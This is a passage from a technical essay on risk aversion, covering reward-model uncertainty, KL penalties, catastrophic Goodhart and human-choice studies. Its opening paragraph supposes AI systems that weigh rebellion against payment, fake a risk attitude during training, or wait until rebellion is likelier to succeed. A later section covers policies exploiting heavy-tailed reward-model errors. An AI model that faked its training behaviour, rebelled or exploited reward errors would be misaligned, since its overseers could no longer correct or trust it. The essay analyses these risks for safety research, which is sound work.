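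The argument fails if the system thinks a successful rebellion is more likely than payment, because no offer can then be large enough. Too much curvature is also a problem, because a system with a very high $\alpha$ would rather steal \$10 with near certainty than earn \$394 with a probability of 51 per cent. Critics add that a system might imitate the desired risk attitude during training, or wait until a rebellion was more likely to succeed. They also expect that useful work, such as running a company, sometimes requires taking risks to gain resources.

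Caution that comes from diminishing returns to resources differs from aversion to spread in the training reward. The training reward is a score that an algorithm uses to change the system's parameters, while resources are things the system could use for almost any goal. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with the training reward. It trains a policy that takes a risk level as an input, and checks how the policy does in the lowest tail of its rewards. If this worked, the policy would give fewer low-scoring responses, but we would learn little about how it would treat a gamble over money. A system could also be cautious about its own wealth and still pick the response with the highest average score. Forethought similarly argues that a system paid in artificial points might become cautious about points but remain willing to gamble with resources to get something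 else it wants.

A pessimistic reward rule needs an estimate of how wrong the score could be. To train risk aversion in resources, developers can instead state the probabilities and prizes of each gamble and calculate the right choice exactly. Risk-averse choices are therefore easy to reward accurately, but they offer no protection when a reward model overrates a response.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) reported the first experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to \$100, then offered it choices between a safe option and a risky one at astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70 per cent, training on preferred and rejected answers to 52 per cent, and directly adjusting the model's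 internal activity to 39 per cent. A reward model trained for the same purpose ranked the risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 per cent of pairs, so recognising the right answer was evidently much easier than giving it. The researchers conclude that the effect carries over to very high stakes but is too inconsistent to rely on.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a character instead. They wrote short first-person statements, for example that money has steeply diminishing value "for me", and gave them to one copy of a language model. They then trained a second copy, which didn't see the statements, to respond as the first would. The training situations were open-ended and didn't include the usual list of options with numerical probabilities.

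Four tests changed the format of the questions, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely". In these tests, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the target option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original format. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The Qwen figures come from the best of twelve descriptions for each model, so they may overstate what a developer should expect from a new one. Training also unintentionally made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

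These choices concern imaginary bank accounts. A model can also choose safely most of the time without having learned the curve, so Dhoot and colleagues included gambles close to the point where a system with $\alpha = 0.01$ would be indifferent. Such a system should accept some of these gambles. The larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every one of them. It had learned to avoid risk, but not how much risk to accept under the curve.

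## When different causes produce the same behaviour

When beliefs were normally distributed, an exponential curve and a variance penalty of 0.5 gave the steady and uncertain responses the same scores, so a system's choice between those responses could not show whether it was using the curve or the penalty. Other causes also produce the same behaviour, some only in a particular example and some in every choice a system could face. The reference penalty, for instance, can make a policy look cautious without using any information about uncertainty.

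### The best policy under a reference penalty

The earlier formula for the best policy has a short proof. For a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward of response $y$ and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

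$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. It is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the total otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\beta \log Z$ is the highest value any policy can reach.

A policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy spreads its choices even when every reward is known. Suppose two responses have known rewards of 1.0 and 1.3, the reference policy gives them equally often, and the penalty has weight $\beta = 1$. The best policy then gives the better response 57 per cent of the time. Its average reward is 1.17 and its penalty is 0.01, for a total of 1.16. Always giving the better response would raise the reward to 1.3 but the penalty to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, for a total of 0.61. The penalty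 alone causes this spread, though an observer might think the policy was hedging against errors in the rewards.

If 1.0 and 1.3 are instead the posterior means of the steady and uncertain responses, the policy is the same. It gives the uncertain response 57 per cent of the time whether that response's spread is 0.2 or 10.

The reference probabilities matter much more. The uncertain response's share falls to 13 per cent if the reference policy gives the steady response nine times as often as the uncertain one, and rises to 92 per cent if that ratio is reversed. The penalty favours whichever response the reference policy already gave more often, which may or may not be safe.

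### The penalty as a game against an adversary

Some theorists nevertheless describe the reference penalty as a protection against errors in the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response $y$, with a negative value for an increase. The adversary can make any set of changes that satisfies

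$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

The penalised objective then equals the policy's average reward after the worst allowed changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \Delta].$$

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\Delta}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big] \le \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 0.$$

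The adversary therefore can't lower the policy's average reward by more than $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and it reaches this limit by setting $\Delta(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. This lowers the reward of responses that the policy gives more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of those it gives less often.

In the example, the adversary lowers the uncertain response's reward by 0.14 and raises the steady one's by 0.16. Both are then worth 1.16, so the policy can't gain by changing how often it gives either. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this equality holds at the optimum for every response the policy gives. Their result covers the KL divergence and the alpha-divergences, the wider family of penalties that includes it.

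Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, had proved a more general version. It covers tasks with many steps and any penalty that is a convex function of how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action. The adversary can choose any reward function but loses points for departing from the original one. With an entropy penalty, which favours policies that spread their choices, this loss grows exponentially as the adversary lowers the rewards further. At a penalty strength of 1, the adversary loses 1.7 points for lowering every reward by 1 point, and 19 points for lowering every reward by 3.

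Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward function. This is weak support for the policy in the example, because the adversary gives both responses a reward of 1.16, and every policy is optimal when all responses have the same reward.

### What the robustness covers

The duality guarantees that, in the example, the policy's average reward is at least 1.16 under every reward function the adversary could have chosen. How useful this guarantee is depends on whether real errors look like the adversary's changes, and they often won't, for two reasons.

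How far the adversary can lower a response's reward depends on how likely the reference policy is to give that response. If that probability is $p$, the adversary can lower the reward by less than $\beta \log(1/p)$, whatever happens to the other rewards. With $\beta = 1$, the limit is 0.69 points for a response with probability one half and 13.8 points for one with probability one in a million. In the example, the steady and uncertain responses have the same limit, although the uncertain one has five times the spread.

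The adversary also has to offset any decrease in reward with an increase elsewhere. By Jensen's inequality again, the average of $\Delta$ under the reference policy is never above zero, so no allowed change lowers the reference policy's average reward. To lower the uncertain response's reward by 0.5, the adversary has to raise the steady one's by at least 1.05. But a reward model can overrate one response and be right about the other. If the uncertain response is really worth 0.8 and the steady one 1.0, the policy's average reward is 0.89, well below the guaranteed 1.16.

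Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the balancing in a small grid world where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. There is no reason to expect a reward model trained on comparisons to make errors paired in this way.

None of this depends on measured uncertainty. If a developer collected a thousand more comparisons, the spreads would shrink, but the adversary's options would stay the same because they depend only on $\beta$ and the reference policy. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent could express uncertainty about its reward through regularisation, and mention learning from human preferences as one application. A developer could do this by raising $\beta$ when the reward model seems unreliable, but that would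 strengthen the pull towards the reference policy for every response, including those whose rewards were well known.

The same policy can also have more than one adversarial reading. Rewarding a policy for its entropy and penalising its KL divergence from a uniform reference policy differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same best policy. In the entropy version, the reference probabilities disappear from the adversary's constraint, which becomes $\sum_y e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$, where $\Delta(y)$ is the amount the adversary subtracts from the reward. Every $\Delta(y)$ must then be zero or negative, so the adversary can only raise rewards. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine used this version in an earlier analysis and concluded that stronger regularisation might make a policy less robust. The KL version gives the opposite result. Because both versions produce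 the same policy, we can't tell from its behaviour which set of reward errors it guards against.

### When a small divergence hides a large error

The argument that limits the adversary also shows when a reference penalty protects against a real error. Let $X$ be the proxy reward minus the true reward. Then for any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{true}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{proxy}] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{X/\beta}\big].$$

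The last term measures how large the errors are on the reference policy's own responses. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the term equals $s^2/(2\beta)$, or 0.5 points when $s$ and $\beta$ are both 1. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, the term is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee at any $\beta$.

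Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the failure can be complete. When errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. They construct one by picking a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of a proxy reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average proxy reward however large $t$ is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows.

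Suppose the reference policy's chance of a proxy reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for large $x$. Its reward then exceeds 1,000 points one time in a billion. A policy that raises this chance to one in a hundred gains more than 10 points on average, with a divergence from the reference policy of 0.15. The reference policy's reward exceeds a million points one time in $10^{18}$. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 also gains more than 10 points on average, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If the proxy reward were normally distributed under the reference policy with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

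A policy so close to the reference gives almost the same responses, so its true reward is almost the same too, provided that the true reward isn't also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A heavy-tailed proxy also makes $Z$ infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the formula for the best policy doesn't apply.

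The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, perhaps with some gain in true reward. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence at a fixed level. Training can then make rare exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, and lose some quality elsewhere. The problem cannot occur if the reward has an upper limit, as it does under the log-sigmoid transformation described earlier.

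If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. But independence is a strong assumption, and unbiased errors alone are not enough. Suppose true rewards are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and the rest have no error. Very high proxy scores then come mostly from mediocre responses with large positive errors, because errors that large are far more common than true rewards that high. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward tends to 0 here. The correct limit appears to be 1, because among the responses with errors, those with higher true rewards need smaller errors to reach the same score. Either way, stricter selection stops helping.

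Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 but gain only about 0.02 points. This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors.

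Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on the true reward, as when optimisation finds features that the proxy scores highly but people dislike. A KL penalty offers no general protection against such errors. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF has worked.

### One formula from two kinds of caution

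The adversary in the reference-penalty game changes the rewards of different responses regardless of how uncertain each reward is. Giving the adversary a different task produces a rule that does depend on uncertainty and is identical to maximising a curved utility function.

Start with the curve. Let $p$ be the beliefs about one response's reward, and let the value of a reward be $u(r) = 1 - e^{-r/\beta}$. The certainty equivalent $c$ then satisfies $e^{-c/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, so

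$$c = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the entropic formula. With $\beta = 1$, it gives the certainty equivalents of 0.98 and 0.80 from earlier.

Now suppose that value is linear in reward but the beliefs may be wrong. An adversary can replace $p$ with any other distribution $q$, at a cost of $\beta$ points per unit of KL divergence between them. The response's score is its worst average after adding that cost:

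$$\min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The algebra is the same as for the best policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is $q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which moves probability from high rewards to low ones. For the uncertain response with $\beta = 1$, this keeps the spread at 1.0 and lowers the average from 1.3 to 0.3. The divergence term adds 0.5, so the score is $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$. For the steady response, the average falls only to 0.96 and the divergence term adds 0.02, which gives 0.98. The uncertain response's score falls more because shifting a wide distribution by a given amount produces less divergence.

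The two derivations give different reasons for caution. A system with the curved utility function treats its probabilities as correct but values extra reward less and less, while one with the worst-case rule values every point equally but allows for errors in its probabilities. Economists call preferences of the second kind multiplier preferences. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) gives axioms for them and connects their parameters to observable choices.

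If the adversary can change every probability that matters, the two systems make the same choice in every case. They can differ if the adversary can't change some of those probabilities. For example, if a flip of a coin known to be fair gives either 0 or 2 points, the curved utility function with $\beta = 1$ values the bet at 0.57 points. The system with the adversary values it at 1 point if the adversary can't change the coin's probabilities.

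### How the simpler rules fit in

Hahami and colleagues obtain three rules for combining an ensemble's scores from the entropic formula. Expanding it for large $\beta$ gives

$$-\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = m - \frac{s^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the low scores lie further from the mean than the high ones. The first correction matches the Arrow-Pratt approximation for this curve. As $\beta$ grows, the corrections vanish and the average remains. For normal beliefs, everything after the variance term is exactly zero, so the formula becomes a variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the sum of exponentials and the formula approaches the ensemble minimum.

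Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1. The average is 1.4, the variance is 1.44 and the minimum is −1:

| $\beta$ | Entropic formula | Average minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −70.60 |

The variance penalty is accurate when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$ it is too small, because it doesn't account for how far the two low scores lie below the rest. At smaller values of $\beta$ it is far too large, and the penalised score falls below every score in the ensemble. A developer who switches from the variance penalty to the minimum therefore changes both the strength of the adversary and the assumed shape of the beliefs.

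Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the reference penalty and for pessimism, so there is no separate variance coefficient to tune. They acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and needn't be equal. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy based on average rewards would give the uncertain response 95 per cent of the time. Under the tied rule, that response scores −3.7 and the other scores 0.8, so the policy would almost never give it. With $\beta = 10$, both policies would give it 51 per cent of the time. Loosening the reference penalty thus makes the tied rule much more pessimistic, even if the developer has learned nothing new about the reward. There may be practical reasons to want this, since a policy that moves further from the reference can exploit more errors, but they don't come from the derivation, and the paper has no experiments that test the tied value.

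### A formula that favours uncertain responses

The same paper derives an optimistic formula, which raises the score of an uncertain response:

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The derivation treats choosing a response as inference. It shifts all rewards so that the highest is zero, then defines success as an event with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. The reference policy is the prior over responses. When rewards are known, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a response, given success, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is the best policy under the reference penalty. When rewards are uncertain, replacing $e^{r/\beta}$ with its average gives the optimistic formula.

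For normal beliefs, the formula adds $s^2/2\beta$ to the average instead of subtracting it. With $\beta = 1$, the steady response scores 1.02 and the uncertain one 1.80. The table shows how often the policy would give the uncertain response, in per cent, if only that response's spread changed:

| Spread of the uncertain response | Average | Pessimistic formula | Optimistic formula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
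| 0.2 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 55 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 46 | 69 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 16 | 91 |

Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic formula as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model, given this definition of success and no concern for robustness. The optimism comes from the definition. Suppose one response has a sure reward of −1 and another has an equal chance of 0 or −2. Both average −1, but with $\beta = 1$ they succeed with probabilities of 37 and 57 per cent. The gamble is better if the developer wants success in this sense, but the responses are equally good if the developer wants reward. The optimistic formula is the certainty equivalent for a utility function that curves upwards, where each extra point of reward is worth more than the one before.

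Conditioning on success also raises the uncertain response's average reward from 1.3 to 2.3, because success is evidence that the reward was high. But a system can't raise a response's reward by giving that response. If the beliefs about each reward stay fixed and only the probabilities of the responses can change, the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of Bayes' rule is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{m(y)/\beta}$, which again gives the uncertain response a 57 per cent share. A Bayesian who maximises expected reward has no reason to use the optimistic formula.

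A smaller technical problem is that normally distributed beliefs about the reward have no upper limit, so no shift can turn $e^{r/\beta}$ into a probability. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation is informal in this case, although the formula still gives a finite score.

### Pessimistic critics as exponential utility

Nauman and Cygan apply exponential utility to the actor-critic methods described earlier, which learn from the lower of two critics' estimates. They argue that well-known algorithms of this kind, such as TD3 and SAC, maximise expected utility rather than expected value. If this were exactly right, their apparent pessimism would be a preference about risk.

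Their theorem takes the critics' estimates as samples of an uncertain value $V$. For a pessimistic system, its utility function amounts to $-e^{-2kV}$, where a larger $k$ means more caution. Expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives a certainty equivalent of about

$$\text{mean} - k \times \text{variance}.$$

The algorithms, however, subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, and taking the lower of two estimates subtracts exactly one standard deviation. Nauman and Cygan's own algorithm also uses the standard deviation, although they justify it with the theorem about the variance.

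The two deductions can be equal at one level of disagreement between the critics but not at others. If $k = 1$ and the critics are 2 points apart, both rules subtract 1 point. If the critics are 0.2 points apart, the lower estimate subtracts 0.1 and the theorem's formula subtracts 0.01. If they are 10 points apart, the deductions are 5 and 25. The two rules would match everywhere only with a different utility function for every level of disagreement.

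No increasing utility function gives a certainty equivalent equal to the lower of two differing estimates, because the average of their utilities is always higher than the utility of the lower one. With exponential utility, the certainty equivalent approaches the lower estimate only as the curve becomes infinitely steep. The theorem therefore explains why these algorithms penalise an action when the estimates disagree, but it gives the wrong size for the penalty.

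Nauman and Cygan's experiments suggest another explanation, that pessimism helps more by correcting overestimated values than by avoiding risk. They trained simulated robots with a pessimistic actor, whose choices supplied the values for learning, and a separate optimistic actor that explored. When the optimistic actor did both jobs, performance fell to 8 or 17 per cent of the full system's, depending on how many updates the networks made per step. The tasks measure average results, which a dislike of risk does not directly improve. But critics that learn from their own estimates often overestimate values, and a deduction can correct that. The explanation is tentative because the comparison also changed which actions the system learned from.

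### What choices in a single setting leave open

Suppose an observer finds that a policy gives the uncertain response 46 per cent of the time and knows that $\beta = 1$. Each of the four causes can account for this figure on its own:

| Cause | Assumption | Steady score | Uncertain score | Share of uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference penalty | the reference policy gives the uncertain response 38% of the time | 1.00 | 1.30 | 46 |
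| Belief correction | the prior has mean 0 and variance 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 46 |
| Explicit margin | lower confidence bound with $k = 0.6$ | 0.88 | 0.70 | 46 |
| Curvature | $u(r) = 1 - e^{-r}$ | 0.98 | 0.80 | 46 |

The values 1.0 and 1.3 are raw scores in the belief-correction row and posterior means in the other rows. The reference policy gives the responses equally often in every row except the reference-penalty row.

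The problem is general. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every response some chance, any reference policy that does the same and any $\beta$, the scores

$$f(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

make $\pi$ the best policy. Its probabilities alone therefore say nothing definite about the scores behind it. An observer who also knows the reference policy and $\beta$ can work out the differences between scores. In the last three rows, that difference is 0.18 points in favour of the steady response. An observer who knows that the original estimates were 1.0 and 1.3 can add that something moved the comparison by 0.48 points, but not what did it.

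The confidence bound with $k = 0.6$ agrees with the curve only because the two responses' spreads happen to add up to 1.2, and a different pair of spreads would generally separate them. A variance penalty of 0.5 agrees with the curve for all normal beliefs, so telling them apart requires responses whose possible rewards are lopsided. If the adversary can change all the probabilities, exponential utility and the worst case over beliefs agree for beliefs of every shape, so no number of choices can tell them apart.

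## How studies of human choice separated risk attitude from curvature

Researchers who study human choice also have trouble telling why a person turns down a gamble. The person may value each extra dollar less than the last, dislike risk itself, or distrust the stated odds, and a record of ordinary gambles often can't show which. Most progress has come from changing something other than the gamble, such as the person's wealth or what they know about the odds.

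### Why all risk aversion is curvature in expected utility theory

In expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to every outcome and ranks gambles by their average utility, with probabilities serving only as weights. If utility rose in a straight line with money, the person would be indifferent between any gamble and its average payout for certain, such as between an even chance of \$10 or nothing and a sure \$5. Under the theory, someone can therefore prefer the sure \$5 only if the second \$5 adds less utility than the first, as Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*.

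The theory doesn't explain why the utility curve bends. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, describe a person who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so the risk premium is one orange. But suppose going from no oranges to three matters as much to this person as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway in value between none and eight, so the person is indifferent without disliking risk at all.

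Other people could make the same choice for different reasons:

| Value of $x$ oranges | Halfway in value between 0 and 8 | Sure amount accepted | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every orange worth the same | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Dyer and Sarin's example | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{x}$ | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Dyer and Sarin call the difference in the last column the relative risk premium. It is positive for a person who dislikes risk itself and negative for one who likes it. The person with the square-root curve looks risk-averse by the usual definition but likes risk itself, because their value curve alone would make them accept two oranges in place of the gamble, and they require three.

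Let $u$ be the utility function that explains choices between gambles, and let $v$ measure how strongly the person feels about each outcome when there is no risk. Dyer and Sarin show that

$$-\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)} = -\frac{v''(x)}{v'(x)} + v'(x)\,r_v,$$

where $r_v$ is the curvature of utility as a function of value. The left side is the usual coefficient of risk aversion. The first term on the right comes from diminishing value and the second from the person's attitude to risk. If someone judges gambles by their average number of oranges but gets less value from each extra orange, the left side is zero, so $r_v$ must be negative.

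Dyer and Sarin accept that this split makes no difference to how gambles are ranked. Some theorists also reject the distinction itself. The economist John Harsanyi argued that preferences between gambles should depend only on how strongly people feel about the outcomes, which would make $u$ and $v$ the same function. Critics reply that the axioms for strength of preference don't cover risk, so they can't determine how a person should respond to it. The split could still help with prediction. Dyer and Sarin conjectured that a person's attitude to risk, once separated from value, would be the same for money as for other goods, even if the utility curves for those goods were quite different.

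### Farmers' values and gambles

*The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference* (Smidts, 1997) studied 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices, to find out whether their value and utility functions differed. Smidts measured each farmer's value function by asking about strength of preference between prices, with no gambles, and each farmer's utility function by asking about risky prices. Because the first set of questions involved no risk, comparing the two functions can show whether diminishing value alone explains risk aversion. If it did, utility would be a straight-line function of value.

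The data clearly favoured an exponential relationship over a straight line. Suppose the worst price has a value $v$ of 0, the best has a value of 1, and utility is proportional to $1 - e^{-kv}$. A farmer with $k = 1$ would rank an even chance of the best or worst price equal to a sure price with a value of 0.38. With $k = -1$, where utility is instead proportional to $e^{v} - 1$, the sure price would have a value of 0.62. For a farmer who cared only about value, it would be 0.5.

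Most of the farmers were intrinsically risk-seeking, like the farmer with $k = -1$, meaning that they took more risk than their own value curves would predict. Diminishing value can therefore counteract a liking for risk, as it often did in this group, as well as explain part of a general dislike of risk.

Smidts repeated the measurements a year later and found no statistically significant change in the farmers' intrinsic risk attitudes. But each farmer's results in the two years were only weakly correlated. Individual attitudes may have changed in ways that cancelled out across the group. Measurement error is at least as likely an explanation, because each farmer's result depends on two estimated curves, either of which could be wrong. The study is good evidence that value and utility differ, but it gives only weak support for treating intrinsic risk attitude as a lasting trait.

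### Whether value can be measured without risk

Separating risk attitude from curvature requires a measure of value that doesn't come from gambles. Dyer and Sarin considered three ways to measure value and found a problem with each. Asking about gambles assumes that attitude to risk plays no part, which is the point at issue. Asking how much people would pay to move from one outcome to another works only if the value of money doesn't depend on the outcome. Asking people directly how strongly they feel relies on introspection, and no observed choice can confirm their answers.

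Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, defend the idea behind the payment method. They imagine a second good that acts as a yardstick for money. Each extra unit of it always has the same value, and having more of it never changes which money gambles a person accepts. The rate at which the person would trade money for this good, with no risk involved, then gives a value function $f$. Alaoui and Penta prove that the utility of money must be either $f$ itself or

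$$u(m) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha f(m)}}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ measures the person's attitude to risk itself and can be negative. This is the same kind of relationship that Smidts found in his farmers. The proof gives the split a meaning that doesn't rest on introspection, and it does so within expected utility theory. In practice, though, a researcher has to find a real good that comes close to the ideal one.

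There is also evidence that introspection works better than its critics expected. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) measured the same people's utility for money in four ways. One method asked them to judge the strength of their preferences, with no choices or risk, and the other three used choices. Two of the choice-based methods gave results that didn't differ significantly from the judgements. The third, which used gambles with a two-thirds chance of the larger prize, gave a different curve when the researchers assumed expected utility.

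The disagreement disappeared when the researchers' analysis allowed for people weighting probabilities unevenly, as in prospect theory. In earlier studies, people had treated a chance of one third roughly at face value but had underweighted a chance of two thirds. Suppose someone values every dollar equally but treats two thirds as if it were one half. They will value a one-third chance of \$100 at \$33, which fits a straight utility function, but a two-thirds chance at \$50 instead of \$67. A researcher who assumes expected utility will conclude that the person's utility curve bends, although the lower value comes only from how the person weights the probability.

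On this account, what Dyer and Sarin treated as curvature in the relation between value and utility is a distortion of probabilities. This distortion may also explain part of the gap that Smidts found. The evidence that the curves agree is that the experiment found no significant differences between them, which does not prove that they are the same. But the experiment could detect differences of some size, since it detected the one in the two-thirds gambles.

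Asking people about their attitude to risk is not a good substitute for measuring it with gambles. *Assessing the construct validity of risk attitude* (Pennings and Smidts, 2000) found that measures based on gambles predicted actual market behaviour better than a questionnaire scale did. Scores on the questionnaire correlated more closely with people's other statements about themselves, such as their intention to reduce risk.

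### A kink at certainty

Another approach is to look for choices that no smooth curve can explain. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007), Choi, Fisman and colleagues had 93 students and staff each make 50 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts. After each decision, a computer picked one account at random and the person earned the tokens in it. In some sessions the accounts were equally likely to be picked, and in others one was twice as likely as the other. Dividing the tokens equally guaranteed the payoff. The researchers varied the rate at which people could trade tokens in one account for tokens in the other. This changed how much people had to give up for a guaranteed payoff, which let the researchers distinguish a smooth curve from a kink.

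With equal odds and a smooth utility function, the best division with something in both accounts satisfies

$$\frac{u'(x_1)}{u'(x_2)} = \frac{p_1}{p_2},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the tokens in each account and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their prices. Echenique (2019) uses this condition in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, a survey of how economists test such theories. If $x_1 = x_2$, the left side is 1, so an equal division is best only when the prices are exactly equal. If tokens in one account cost 10 per cent more, a person with logarithmic utility will put 10 per cent more tokens in the other. Greater curvature makes the response smaller but never removes it.

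Many people instead kept the certain payoff over a range of prices. Choi and colleagues described this with a rule that gives extra weight to the worse outcome. For equal odds, it maximises

$$\min\{a\,u(x_1) + u(x_2),\; u(x_1) + a\,u(x_2)\}.$$

If $a = 1$, this is expected utility. If $a$ is larger, the person's preferences have a kink where the two payoffs are equal, and an equal division stays best as long as the price ratio is between $1/a$ and $a$. With $a = 1.18$, the person still chooses the certain payoff when the prices differ by 10 per cent.

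A lower confidence bound produces the same kink, so it also shows first-order risk aversion. For two equally likely payoffs, the mean minus $k$ standard deviations gives the lower payoff a weight of $(1+k)/2$ and the higher one a weight of $(1-k)/2$. This is the rule above with a linear $u$ and $a = (1+k)/(1-k)$, so $a = 1.18$ corresponds to $k = 0.08$.

The kink matters most when little is at stake. For an even chance of gaining or losing a share $h$ of one's wealth, Choi and colleagues give the approximate premium, also as a share of wealth, as

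$$\frac{a-1}{a+1}\,h + \frac{2a\gamma}{(a+1)^2}\,h^2,$$

where $\gamma$ measures the curvature of $u$. In the sessions with equal odds, the median estimates were about 1.18 for $a$ and 0.44 for $\gamma$. With those values, the kink accounts for 97 per cent of the premium when 1 per cent of wealth is at stake, but for only about 43 per cent when half of it is.

Choi and colleagues first checked that people's choices were consistent enough to reflect stable preferences. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, most of the real participants were close to 1, while only 12 of 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random scored above 0.9. After excluding 13 people whose choices were inconsistent or followed a rule the model couldn't fit, they estimated preferences for the other 80 and found a kink in the preferences of 56.

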